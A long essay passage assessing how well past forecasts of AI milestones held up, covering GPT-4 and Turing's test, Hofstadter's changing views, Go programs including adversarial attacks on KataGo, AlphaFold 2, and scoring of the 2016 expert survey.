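GPT-4 could both hold a conversation well enough to meet Turing's forecast and write a good school essay. It reached the first milestone 23 years after Turing's date of 2000, and the second almost three years before the date forecast in the 2016 survey. The tasks are not identical, but anyone who describes both as "fluent machine-written language" can cite GPT-4 as an example of AI arriving either later or earlier than forecast.

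Neither forecast was bad. Turing's milestone took about 1.5 times as long as he expected, and the researchers' milestone took about 0.7 times as long as they expected. For each of these errors, the lognormal model with σ = 1 gives an unbiased forecast more than a one-in-three chance of missing by at least as much in the same direction. Measured in years, Turing's error is eight times larger, mostly because he was forecasting fifty years ahead.

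The economist Bryan Caplan's forecast was much further off, even though he had already used ChatGPT. In January 2023 he gave it one of his midterm exams, and it got a D. He then bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. In March 2023 he graded GPT-4 on the same midterm, and it scored 73 out of 100, an A.

The bet requires five A's, so the first A, in March 2023, did not formally win it. But if Caplan thought even odds were fair, he gave AI less than a 50% chance of reaching that standard within six years, and the first A took two months. Caplan is a well-known bettor with a long winning record, and he had just tested the product on a task he knew very well, but this inside view led him to expect too little.

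### Did anyone expect scale to be enough?

GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in size, so a forecaster who had expected size alone to produce fluent text would have been close to right. In January 2020, between the two releases, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how a model's prediction error falls as it grows. Each tenfold increase in parameters cut the error by about 16%, as long as data and computation were not limiting factors. By that rule, a model with 175 billion parameters should have an error about 30% lower than one with 1.5 billion.

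This was a good quantitative forecast of prediction error, and GPT-3 came close to the predicted trend. But nobody knew how to convert a 30% lower error into the quality of essays or conversations, so the forecast could not supply a date for the milestones that people cared about. OpenAI's decision to pay for GPT-3 shows that some of its researchers expected the extra size to be useful, but not that they expected readers to mistake its articles for a journalist's.

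There seems to be no dated public forecast from before GPT-2 that a larger next-word predictor would write fluently by 2020. Some researchers revised their forecasts after seeing GPT-2. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 in which forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier since 2016. Planned Obsolescence quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, telling a Senate hearing in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. As with AlphaFold 2, there is no earlier dated forecast to compare with this surprise.

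Making models larger was not quite enough for conversation, either. ChatGPT also needed training on people's ratings of responses, and judges consistently took GPT-4.5 for a human only when it was told to adopt a persona.

### What critics thought would stay out of reach

Critics of GPT-2 and GPT-3 mostly agreed that the models were fluent but questioned what lay behind the fluency, and they generally put no dates on their doubts. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language could not learn its meaning. One of their examples was GPT-2's inability to reliably complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI described a few weeks before their paper appeared at a conference, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing some examples. This undermines their arithmetic example but does not refute their argument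 about meaning.

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd test, published a list of GPT-3's mistakes. Given a story in which a thirsty person pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. Marcus and Davis took these mistakes as a sign that the approach itself was at fault, so they did not expect scaling it up to fix them. Hofstadter made a similar criticism of GPT-3 in 2022.

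In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. He said this would be true even of a hypothetical "GPT-5000". ChatGPT came out ten months later and could correctly say what happens to the object, so his forecast was wrong.

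After ChatGPT's release, *A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head*, in The New York Review of Books, tested it with the questions from the conversations Turing imagined in 1950. Turing's imagined machine declined to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry, while ChatGPT produced a bad poem. ChatGPT also got a simple chess problem wrong and readily agreed that "a spring day" or "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line.

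According to the essay, people who said ChatGPT had passed the Turing test had probably not run it for five minutes with a hidden human, which was a fair complaint in 2023. The essay also reported that teachers could learn to spot machine-written essays with a little practice, "at least for the moment". Jones and Bergen later found that interrogators who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably better at picking out the human.

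## Hofstadter's change of mind about AI in 2023

Hofstadter criticized GPT-3 in 2022. A year later he said that progress in AI terrified him and that machines might soon overtake people. AI had taken less time than he expected. That looks like evidence against Hofstadter's law, his joke that everything takes longer than expected, but it depends on what he had expected, and his published remarks on that go back to 1979.

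### Chess and music

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* includes ten questions about AI with speculative answers, which Hofstadter called personal opinions that might change. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and he answered no. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of Hofstadter's, explains where this idea came from in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Experiments had shown that expert chess players recognise kinds of position instead of searching through huge numbers of moves. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, convinced Hofstadter that programs without this ability would never match the best humans.

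In this speculation, Hofstadter gave no date but predicted that general intelligence would come before unbeatable chess, or at the same time. Deep Blue's win in 1997 proved this wrong. The book therefore contains two opposite errors about chess. The people Hofstadter used to illustrate his law had expected a computer champion too soon, while he expected one only once machines had general intelligence.

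In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis already considered the speculation disproved after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, in February 1996, although Kasparov won. But Davis, who later helped design the Winograd test, defended the idea behind the speculation. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Davis added that even if a later program won, a reasoner who could do this would still be far more adaptable than one that couldn't.

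Hofstadter reacted to the same match by lowering his opinion of chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a New York Times reporter, in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared the program's method to flying without flapping one's wings. He still held this view in 2013, when he said in a magazine profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* that Deep Blue played very good chess, "so what?" This may be a reasonable conclusion about chess, but someone who decides after each success that the task never needed intelligence has no reason to expect intelligent machines any sooner.

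Hofstadter found computer-composed music harder to dismiss. In 1979 he had scorned the idea that a cheap music box might soon produce pieces that Bach or Chopin could have written. In 1995 he played through a mazurka by EMI, a program the composer David Cope had been developing since 1981. The program cut a composer's works into fragments and reassembled them under rules that kept the result coherent. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter recalls being "truly shaken" by how expressive the mazurka was. When he played short pieces to lecture audiences, about a third of the listeners usually failed to pick out the real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin.

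Hofstadter feared that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce the music that moved him most. The idea that people are a kind of machine did not worry him, because he had long believed it.

### Translation and GPT-3

In January 2018 The Atlantic published Hofstadter's essay on machine translation, which ArtsJournal reprinted as *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018). He gave Google Translate a sentence about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned rather than the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show that one car is his and the other hers. He then wrote a French version that made the owners' sexes clear, but the program translated it back into English with "his own car" for both. It also translated a Chinese title for a scholar who served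 the emperor as "South study walking".

A friend asked whether a million or a billion times more data would make the program's translations essentially perfect. Hofstadter thought not, because more data would not give it ideas. He believed that machines would translate admirably only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people. He called that "extremely far away", then immediately added that this, at least, was what he fervently hoped. He also said he would bow out if a machine wrote an artistic, witty novel in rhyming verse, but he gave no date for when that might happen.

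The blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) agreed with Hofstadter that Google Translate was usually worse than good human translators, but objected that a translation should be judged by its quality, regardless of whether a machine produces it the way a person would. Hofstadter had come close to saying this when he compared Deep Blue's chess playing to flying without flapping wings.

Hofstadter's examples were fair criticisms of the program he tested, but his prediction about data was less accurate. Within a few years, language models trained on far more text were translating much better without being given human experiences. These networks were also larger and had a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

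In 2022 Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. It answered that the record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. In his Economist article *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. In 2023 a reader tried some of the questions on GPT-4 and found that it handled them correctly.

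Hofstadter wrote in that article that a machine that knew itself as well as a person does, which he thought consciousness required, was "at least decades away". People sometimes read this as a broader forecast that human-level AI was decades away. The article, published before ChatGPT existed, also shows his surprise at the pace of AI. He wrote that his record as a predictor was unimpressive, that he had never expected to see such accomplishments in his lifetime, and that readers shouldn't hold him to his estimate because the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

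In August 2022, three and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hofstadter was still enjoying the mistakes of machine translation. In *Wacky Jabber*, published in Inference, he describes inventing a paragraph of meaningless Swedish-sounding words and giving it to Google Translate and DeepL, while a friend tried the Chinese program Baidu. All three returned solemn-sounding English gibberish, and each version was different. He granted that such programs had improved greatly, but thought the results showed that they understood nothing.

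### The interview and the essay

Hofstadter's change of mind became widely known through an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, which appeared online at the end of June 2023. According to Global Nerdy's *Douglas Hofstadter, Gödel, Escher, Bach* (2023), they also talked about how he came to write the book. He recalled learning about computers around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. AI seemed to him an attempt to make rigid machines behave fluidly, and he had thought it would take hundreds of years to get anywhere near a human mind.

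Then computers began to win at chess and Go, translate, answer hard questions and write poetry. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) quotes him saying the accelerating progress "completely caught me off guard". He feared that AI would soon eclipse humanity. Asked how soon, he replied that part of him said five years, part said 20, and part had no idea.

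The method surprised Hofstadter as much as the speed. He had argued for decades that a mind depends on loops in which a system perceives and represents itself. When a language model chooses a word, signals pass through its network in only one direction, and he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. The model does read its own earlier words before choosing the next one, which forms a kind of loop outside the network. Hofstadter's theory of what the task required made it seem further off than it was, as had happened to CASP's organisers with protein structure.

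About two weeks later, the New York Times columnist David Brooks reported a phone call with Hofstadter, who regards finding the essence of a situation as the core of intelligence. Hofstadter told Brooks that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time, and that people would have to grant such machines "some degree of consciousness". This was a large change from the Economist article, though some degree of consciousness is much less than the full self-knowledge he had said was decades away.

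Between the interview and the column, The Atlantic published an essay by Hofstadter in which he sounded like the critic he had been in 2018. He was responding to a text GPT-4 had written in his voice to explain why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder reports that he called the text "a travesty from top to bottom" and said he was baffled that so many insightful people let such systems do intellectual work for them.

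The two attitudes are mostly compatible, because in the essay Hofstadter was judging what GPT-4 could write in 2023, while in the interview he was worried about how fast such systems were improving. He also said in the interview that the systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people. The essay's main warning was that even a bad imitation can be dangerous if people believe it.

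Hofstadter's essay and his comments to Brooks still differ on whether these systems understand. In the essay he stressed that they had no experience of anything but text, but he asked Brooks how anyone could say that a machine lacked understanding if it did this kind of thinking sensibly. He may not have made up his mind.

### Earlier signs of fear

Mitchell's book shows that Hofstadter already had this fear in 2014. In May of that year she went with him to a meeting with about 20 Google engineers, where he told them, "I am terrified." He admitted that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. He said that until recently he had seen no chance of human-level AI in his lifetime or even his children's. Several of the engineers expected it within 30 years, while Mitchell didn't expect it within a century. Most of her quotations come from an interview with him after the meeting. She published them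 in 2019, so hindsight about ChatGPT can't have influenced her account.

Hofstadter expressed his fear publicly, as well as his confident criticism. He had written publicly about his distress over EMI long before the meeting, and he organised public symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. Even in the 2018 essay, he said he had tested Google Translate partly out of terror that the end of human translators might be near.

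Fear is also different from a forecast, since people can dread something they think has a 5% chance of happening. In an interview that Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* linked to in June 2008, Hofstadter was relieved rather than frightened. Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* quotes him as being very glad that AI still had "a very very long ways to go", and as saying he would have been extremely upset if it had come close to human intelligence. In 2014 he was still very sceptical of Kurzweil's forecasts, but worried that they might be wrong only about the timing. In a podcast released on 1 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT, Mitchell said that language models disturbed Hofstadter and that he wasn't sure what to think. By mid-2023 he thought it quite possible that what he feared would happen soon.

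Hofstadter was still frightened two years later. Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, asked him about an approaching explosion of machine intelligence. Hofstadter called it very possible but said he couldn't give a time frame. He then described an essay he wrote in about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether our machine successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to change it to 2033.

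Those years are the closest Hofstadter came to giving a series of dates. The distance shrank from 500 years to about a century and then to eight years, and the first revision came in the 1990s, decades before ChatGPT. But the years are from titles recalled long afterwards, and he never said he thought 2493 or 2093 was as likely as not.

Mitchell has been surprised too. On Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* in August 2026, she said she would never have dreamed that training models on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI to where it is now. She is Hofstadter's former student, so her view is hardly independent of his, but her surprise makes it less likely that his was just a matter of temperament.

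### Does his surprise count against his law?

Programmers usually apply Hofstadter's law to work that somebody has taken on and estimated. Hofstadter and his students built computer models of mental processes, but he had no plan to build a human-level machine by a certain year. "Hundreds of years" was a judgement that the goal was remote, so it has no bearing on the usual version of the law. Hut's hundred years for Go similarly had no bearing on DeepMind's schedule.

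Hofstadter's own example of his law was computer chess, which many people had made guesses about without building anything, so the law could be read as applying to onlookers' forecasts too. On that reading, anything that takes less time than expected is a counterexample. But a machine to rival the human mind, which he had thought was hundreds of years away, had not arrived when he gave the interview, and only his forecast had changed. If such a machine takes until 2060, his guesses of five and 20 years will be new examples of his law. Fluent conversation and machine-written poetry had arrived, but he had never given dates for those.

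There is also no sign that he reached "hundreds of years" by lengthening a shorter estimate to allow for the law. He gave the complexity of the mind as his reason. His wishes may have mattered too. Kahneman and Tversky thought wishful thinking partly explained why people underestimate how long their own tasks will take. Hofstadter wanted human-level AI to stay far away, so wishful thinking would have made his date too late. He half admitted this in 2018 when he followed his prediction with a hope, but nobody can tell how much the hope affected the prediction.

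Hofstadter's forecasts can't be scored, because he gave no median date, probability or resolution criteria. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, it will be early by any reading of "hundreds of years", but the size of the mistake depends on the reading. In the lognormal model with σ = 1, a median of 200 years from 1979 gives a 9% chance of arrival by 2030, and a median of 500 years gives 1%. His later guesses of five and 20 years are no easier to score. Counted from mid-2023, they end in 2028 and 2043, so an arrival in 2035 would be seven years later than the first and eight years earlier than the second.

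Hofstadter is also a single case, and his case is famous because he changed his mind. Newspapers had nothing to report about a critic of AI whose opinion was the same in 2023 as in 2018.

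## Whether the early milestones were narrower than forecasters meant

One defence of a forecast that proved too late is that the forecaster had something bigger in mind. On this view, people who put a Go champion or a fluent machine decades away were estimating when machines would have general intelligence, because they thought these tasks required it. Machines then did the tasks without it. The forecasts were therefore not too late, because general intelligence has not arrived yet.

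Some people did expect a milestone to require broader intelligence. Hofstadter, for example, once thought that any unbeatable chess program would be intelligent enough to get bored with chess. We can check whether a particular forecaster thought this way by looking at the written criteria, the reasons given at the time, and what the forecaster accepted afterwards. The written criteria should count most, because they define the event. The reasons should count less, because a person can forecast that event for a bad reason. Reactions afterwards are the weakest evidence, though an admission of error is some evidence if the forecaster could have made an excuse instead.

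A forecaster who says a task requires general intelligence is also predicting that no shortcut exists. Suppose that in 1997 someone was certain that champion-level Go required general intelligence, and gave general intelligence a 1% chance of arriving by 2016. They could give a champion-level Go program at most a 1% chance by then. If they had instead allowed a 20% chance that a shortcut existed, and a 50% chance that someone would find it by 2016 if it did, the figure would have been about 11%. Ignoring possible shortcuts is a forecasting mistake, so a milestone can still count as earlier than forecast when the reason it came early is that a narrow system was enough to reach it.

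### Go and humanlike intuition

The sceptics of 1997 did link Go to human thought. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), which also contains Hut's hundred-year forecast, quotes David Fotland, the programmer of Many Faces of Go. He called brute-force search worthless for Go and said "you have to make a program play smart like a person". The reporter, George Johnson, added that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". Fotland held a similar view five years later. The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing’s Future* (2002) quotes him as saying a strong Go program would teach programmers more about humanlike thinking than a strong chess program would.

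Part of this reasoning held up. Johnson wrote that a decent program would have to recognise subtle patterns, and AlphaGo's networks learned to do that from experts' games. But he wrongly inferred that a program with this ability would be close to human intelligence in general.

After AlphaGo's win, Johnson accepted the result but withdrew the inference. In the 2016 article that Deccan Herald reprinted, he quoted his old sentence about "the real thing" and wrote that it no longer seemed so true. Hut conceded that his prediction was far off, and did not argue that AlphaGo had won without humanlike understanding. In Johnson's article, Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, made the narrowness argument. She said that AlphaGo recognised only patterns on Go boards, could not generalise even to similar games with different rules, and needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few.

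Most of the dated forecasts about Go did not depend on general intelligence. Hearn counted doublings of computer power, Yamashita extended a trend, and Levy doubted that programmers could extract experts' knowledge. Coulom named a specific event, a win without a handicap.

### Programs that lose to bad play

Experiments with deliberately strange opponents provide the best evidence that Go programs lack something human players have. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to its parameters. It learned only from its own moves in these games, so it was trained to beat KataGo rather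 than to play Go well.

The first adversary that researchers trained against KataGo, a Go program, won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which exploited the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked this by forbidding such passes, then trained another adversary against KataGo with this protection. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

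The ring attack won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

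KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings of stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Newly trained attacks beat every defence, though each could stop an old attack.

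| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice with rings, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer suggested an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post arguing that a program strong humans can beat is not superhuman. He was over 70% confident that the network had learned a simple way of counting the free points next to a group of stones, which works more than 99.9% of the time but fails on rings. If he is right, the transformer's failure suggests that his explanation applies to more than one type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the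 programs learn too little from playing only copies of themselves.

These results support the claim that Go programs use a substitute for human understanding, since amateurs easily learn to handle rings. They don't change the date of the milestone, because the forecasts were about beating the best players, and AlphaGo did that. But the attack shows how much the result depended on what the opponent knew, and Lee might have won in 2016 if he had known about it. Nobody outside DeepMind could test AlphaGo for this weakness, because the company never released it, but the attack also worked against several other programs trained in similar ways.

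In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 by playing well rather than by using a trick. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat KataGo, though people using the ring attack had already done so. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Shin had a two-stone head start. That put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo still won one of the three games on those terms, so it is far stronger than Shin on equal terms.

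### Go with only a human's practice

In their 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, Grace and colleagues included a Go milestone that answers one of Mitchell's complaints. They asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. The program would have to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo.

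The 42 researchers who responded gave a median of 17.6 years, or early 2034. They answered within months of AlphaGo's win, so they clearly saw efficient learning as a separate and much harder achievement. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took 4.9 million practice games to surpass the version that had beaten Lee. This was a large improvement, but still about 100 times Lee's total. No program seems to have met the limit since.

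Whether this milestone is late depends on how one combines the survey answers. Asterisk, which marked it as not yet reached in 2023, gives its forecast date as mid-2024. The milestone is now more than two years late by that date, but it isn't due for another seven years by the date in the survey paper.

The wording limits the number of games but not the computation spent on each one, so a program could study every position in its 50,000 games for far longer than any person could. A program that won this way would meet the written criterion, but someone would probably object that it was not learning as people do.

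### What AlphaFold 2 did not predict

DeepMind announced that it had solved the 50-year-old problem of "protein folding" (Curry, 2020). That phrase can mean predicting a protein's final shape or explaining how the chain gets there. In the 1960s, the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could not find its shape by trying every possibility at random, and proposed that it passes through a series of intermediate states. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted final shapes but not those intermediate states.

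*DeepMind and CASP14*, which the protein crystallographer Helliwell wrote four days after the announcement, lists several other limits. The path of a protein's chain is less informative than the exact position of every atom, which determines what the protein does. Proteins also move, so a single shape doesn't fully explain how they work. About a third of them contain metals and many bind to small molecules, and researchers still had to locate both by experiment. Some of these gaps have since narrowed.

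| Limit in 2020 | Progress since |
|---|---|
| Complexes of several proteins | Mostly closed for the contest's targets by 2022 |
| No estimate of accuracy without a laboratory structure | Closed: the version released in 2021 gives a confidence score for each amino acid |
| Metals and other small molecules | Partly closed: AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts where they bind, but users must specify which ones are present |
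| Motion | Partly closed: newer models such as Microsoft's BioEmu (2025) generate a range of shapes for one protein |
| The folding process | Still open for AlphaFold, which predicts finished shapes |

The contest's organisers stated these limits in their original press release. Helliwell quotes a note in it saying that the targets were single proteins or parts of them, and that complexes were "a next frontier". DeepMind also worked on a long-standing problem rather than substituting an easier one. In 1973 Anfinsen wrote that predicting a protein's shape in advance was becoming more realistic. He thought progress would come from data on how sequences relate to structures, together with better theories of the energy involved. AlphaFold 2 relied mostly on the data.

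AlQuraishi's 2018 forecast is the clearest test because he defined "solved" in advance by a score on single proteins. When AlphaFold 2 met that definition two years early, he did not say he had meant something harder. If his definition had included protein complexes, the good results on them in 2022 would have made his forecast almost exactly right.

### Fluency, truth and understanding

A machine can write fluently without being reliable. Suppose two language models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. For the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other makes up answers. Both may write equally well, but a reader can trust everything the first model asserts and only 60% of what the second does. Language models still sometimes guess in this way, and their fluency makes the guesses harder to notice.

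The 2016 survey had separate questions about writing and about getting facts right. A teacher would mark down a school essay full of errors, but one with some errors could still earn high grades. In 2022, ChatGPT could write essays that met that standard, even though it often invented facts.

One of the factual questions set a much stricter standard. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to use answers it found on the internet to respond to any easily searched question, such as how many species of lizard live in Great Britain, better than an expert with internet access. The median forecast was mid-2023. Asterisk counts the milestone as reached in 2022, but that seems generous, because ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out. If systems first met the standard in 2024 or 2025, this milestone came one or two years late, while the essay-writing milestone came early. Someone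 who treated fluency and factual reliability as one ability would have missed this difference.

Understanding is harder to judge because few forecasters defined it. Turing proposed his imitation game to replace the question of whether machines can think, so a machine could fulfil his forecast by imitating people well without understanding anything. The Winograd schemas were meant to test common sense, but language models may have met the written criterion by using a substitute for it. Their success was neither early nor late, because the schemas' designers had given no date. Hofstadter also gave no date for his view that excellent translation would require human experience.

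### If narrow methods did not count

Forecasters can require more than a narrow success, but they have to say so in advance. The survey did this simply by including a question about limited practice. If Coulom had meant a program that learned as efficiently as a person, he could have said so in one sentence. Adding that requirement after AlphaGo's win would replace an eight-year error with a forecast that nobody can yet show to be wrong.

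Broader versions of some milestones also arrived soon afterwards. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. MuZero, published in 2020, mastered the same games and many Atari video games without being given the rules. If we treat MuZero as the real milestone instead of AlphaGo, Coulom's forecast is still four years too late, down from eight, and Levy's is still 15 years too late, down from 19.

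AlphaZero and MuZero still needed a newly trained network for each game, so a general learning method doesn't fully resolve Mitchell's complaint that a trained program could not switch to a similar game with different rules. It also doesn't resolve her complaint about the number of examples.

The narrowness argument lets forecasters change what they meant afterwards, so it would also excuse forecasts that were too early. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing but play chess. If a narrow method can't fulfil a forecast about Go, Deep Blue didn't fulfil the forecasts about chess. Simon's famous 30-year error, the standard example of AI running late, would then have no arrival date to measure it from and would disappear along with the early arrivals. Hinton could likewise excuse part of his error about radiologists by saying, as he later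 did, that he had meant only image analysis.

### Regrading the forecasts

Going by the written criteria first, and by reasons and later reactions where the criteria are unclear, gives these results.

| Forecast | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hut and Coulom on Go | Both described a computer beating humans, with no limit on the method | Still early |
| Go with a human's practice | The extra requirement was in the question | Not early; late or not yet due |
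| AlQuraishi on proteins, 2018 | His target score covered single proteins | Still early, by two years |
| Biologists said to have expected decades | They left no dated criteria | Cannot be judged |
| School essay, 2016 survey | It asked for good grades, not perfect reliability | Early or on time, depending on how the answers are combined |
| Easily searched facts, 2016 survey | It required better answers than an expert's | Roughly on time, perhaps slightly late |
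| Turing on the imitation game | He asked only for successful imitation | Still late |
| Hofstadter on translation | He tied it to human experience but gave no date | Cannot be judged |

Hut's forecast is the most debatable entry, because he spoke casually to a reporter for an article that linked Go to human intelligence. But his own prediction was about when a computer would beat humans at the game, and he accepted AlphaGo's win as proof that he was wrong.

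## What expert surveys show when their dates come due

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the source of the forecast dates for school essays and Python code, is the best list of AI milestones made before the outcomes were known. It covered 32 tasks, and some questions were about what would be possible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

### How the 2016 survey worked

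Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) answered. Each person received four tasks at random from a set of 32, which ranged from folding laundry to proving new theorems. At least 24 people judged each task.

The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. This definition protects forecasters from errors that have nothing to do with technology, such as the failed forecast that Alphabet would win a protein contest it did not enter. But it also makes the survey harder to grade, because a task that no laboratory has attempted might still be feasible.

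### Two ways of asking

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would be until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both kinds of question.

The two groups' answers did not match. One question asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median respondent who gave years gave a 50% chance of this happening within 40 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities gave only a 30% chance for the same period. A typing error made the question say 40 years instead of 50, which allows an exact comparison. If such machines arrive in 2060, they will be late by the first group's forecast and probably early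 by the second's.

A change of wording had an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every task, and others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation. The combined forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations, although a machine that can carry out every task can presumably carry out every occupation.

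The same gap appears in the answers about the 32 narrower tasks. Grace (2017) counted how many of them the median respondent thought would probably be feasible within ten years, and got 28 from one form of the question and 16 from the other. The median probabilities for 2026 add up to 12.9 tasks. The answers in years imply about 18.5, if we interpolate between each task's 10%, 50% and 90% dates. If 15 tasks had become feasible by mid-2026, the half of the sample asked for probabilities would have expected too few, and the half asked for years too many.

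The dates in the survey paper are averages of the two groups' answers, and the averaging method also affects them. The paper's median forecast for AI beating professional game testers at every Atari game is 8.8 years, or early 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* combined the 2016 answers differently and got late 2033.

### The first scorings

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded all 32 tasks six and a half years after the survey, using only the answers given in years. He compared the forecasts for five and a half years with what laboratories had publicly done after six and a half, because a laboratory might need a year to carry out a feasible task. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible, and judged that laboratories had done ten. He was 90% confident that the right count was between 7 and 15.

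The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, which he later revised to 0.21. When he made every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter, the score worsened to 0.26 or more in both cases. This is good evidence against a large bias in either direction over the first few years.

The result is weaker evidence of skill. Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The researchers therefore predicted the number of tasks well, but did little better than such a person at predicting which ones. Levermore's method was a little unfair to them because it rounded probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he counted 10%. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers ordered the tasks better than chance.

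Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total, as they did in the Metaculus tournament.

Two other early assessments also found no clear tendency for the forecasts to be too early or too late. Asterisk counted six tasks that the researchers had expected too early and six too late, and called the forecasts "just right". *Forecasting AI Progress* used a stricter standard and an earlier cut-off. It counted two milestones that had happened by January 2022, when the researchers had expected 3.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

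### The ten-year forecasts in 2026

One way to avoid the censoring problem is to compare the number of tasks met by mid-2026 with the number the researchers expected by then. Excluding language, speech, songs and coding leaves 17 tasks, and the table shows ten whose status is fairly clear. Half of the respondents gave the probabilities, and the other half gave the waits.

| Task | Chance of being feasible by 2026 | Median wait | Outcome by mid-2026 |
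|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | 3 years | Met in 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | 10 years | Met in 2020, but disputed |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into groups | 50% | 4.5 years | Met in 2021 |
| Turn a short video into a 3D scene and film it from a new angle | 50% | 10 years | Met in 2021 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists of numbers than in training | 50% | 5 years | Met in 2022 |
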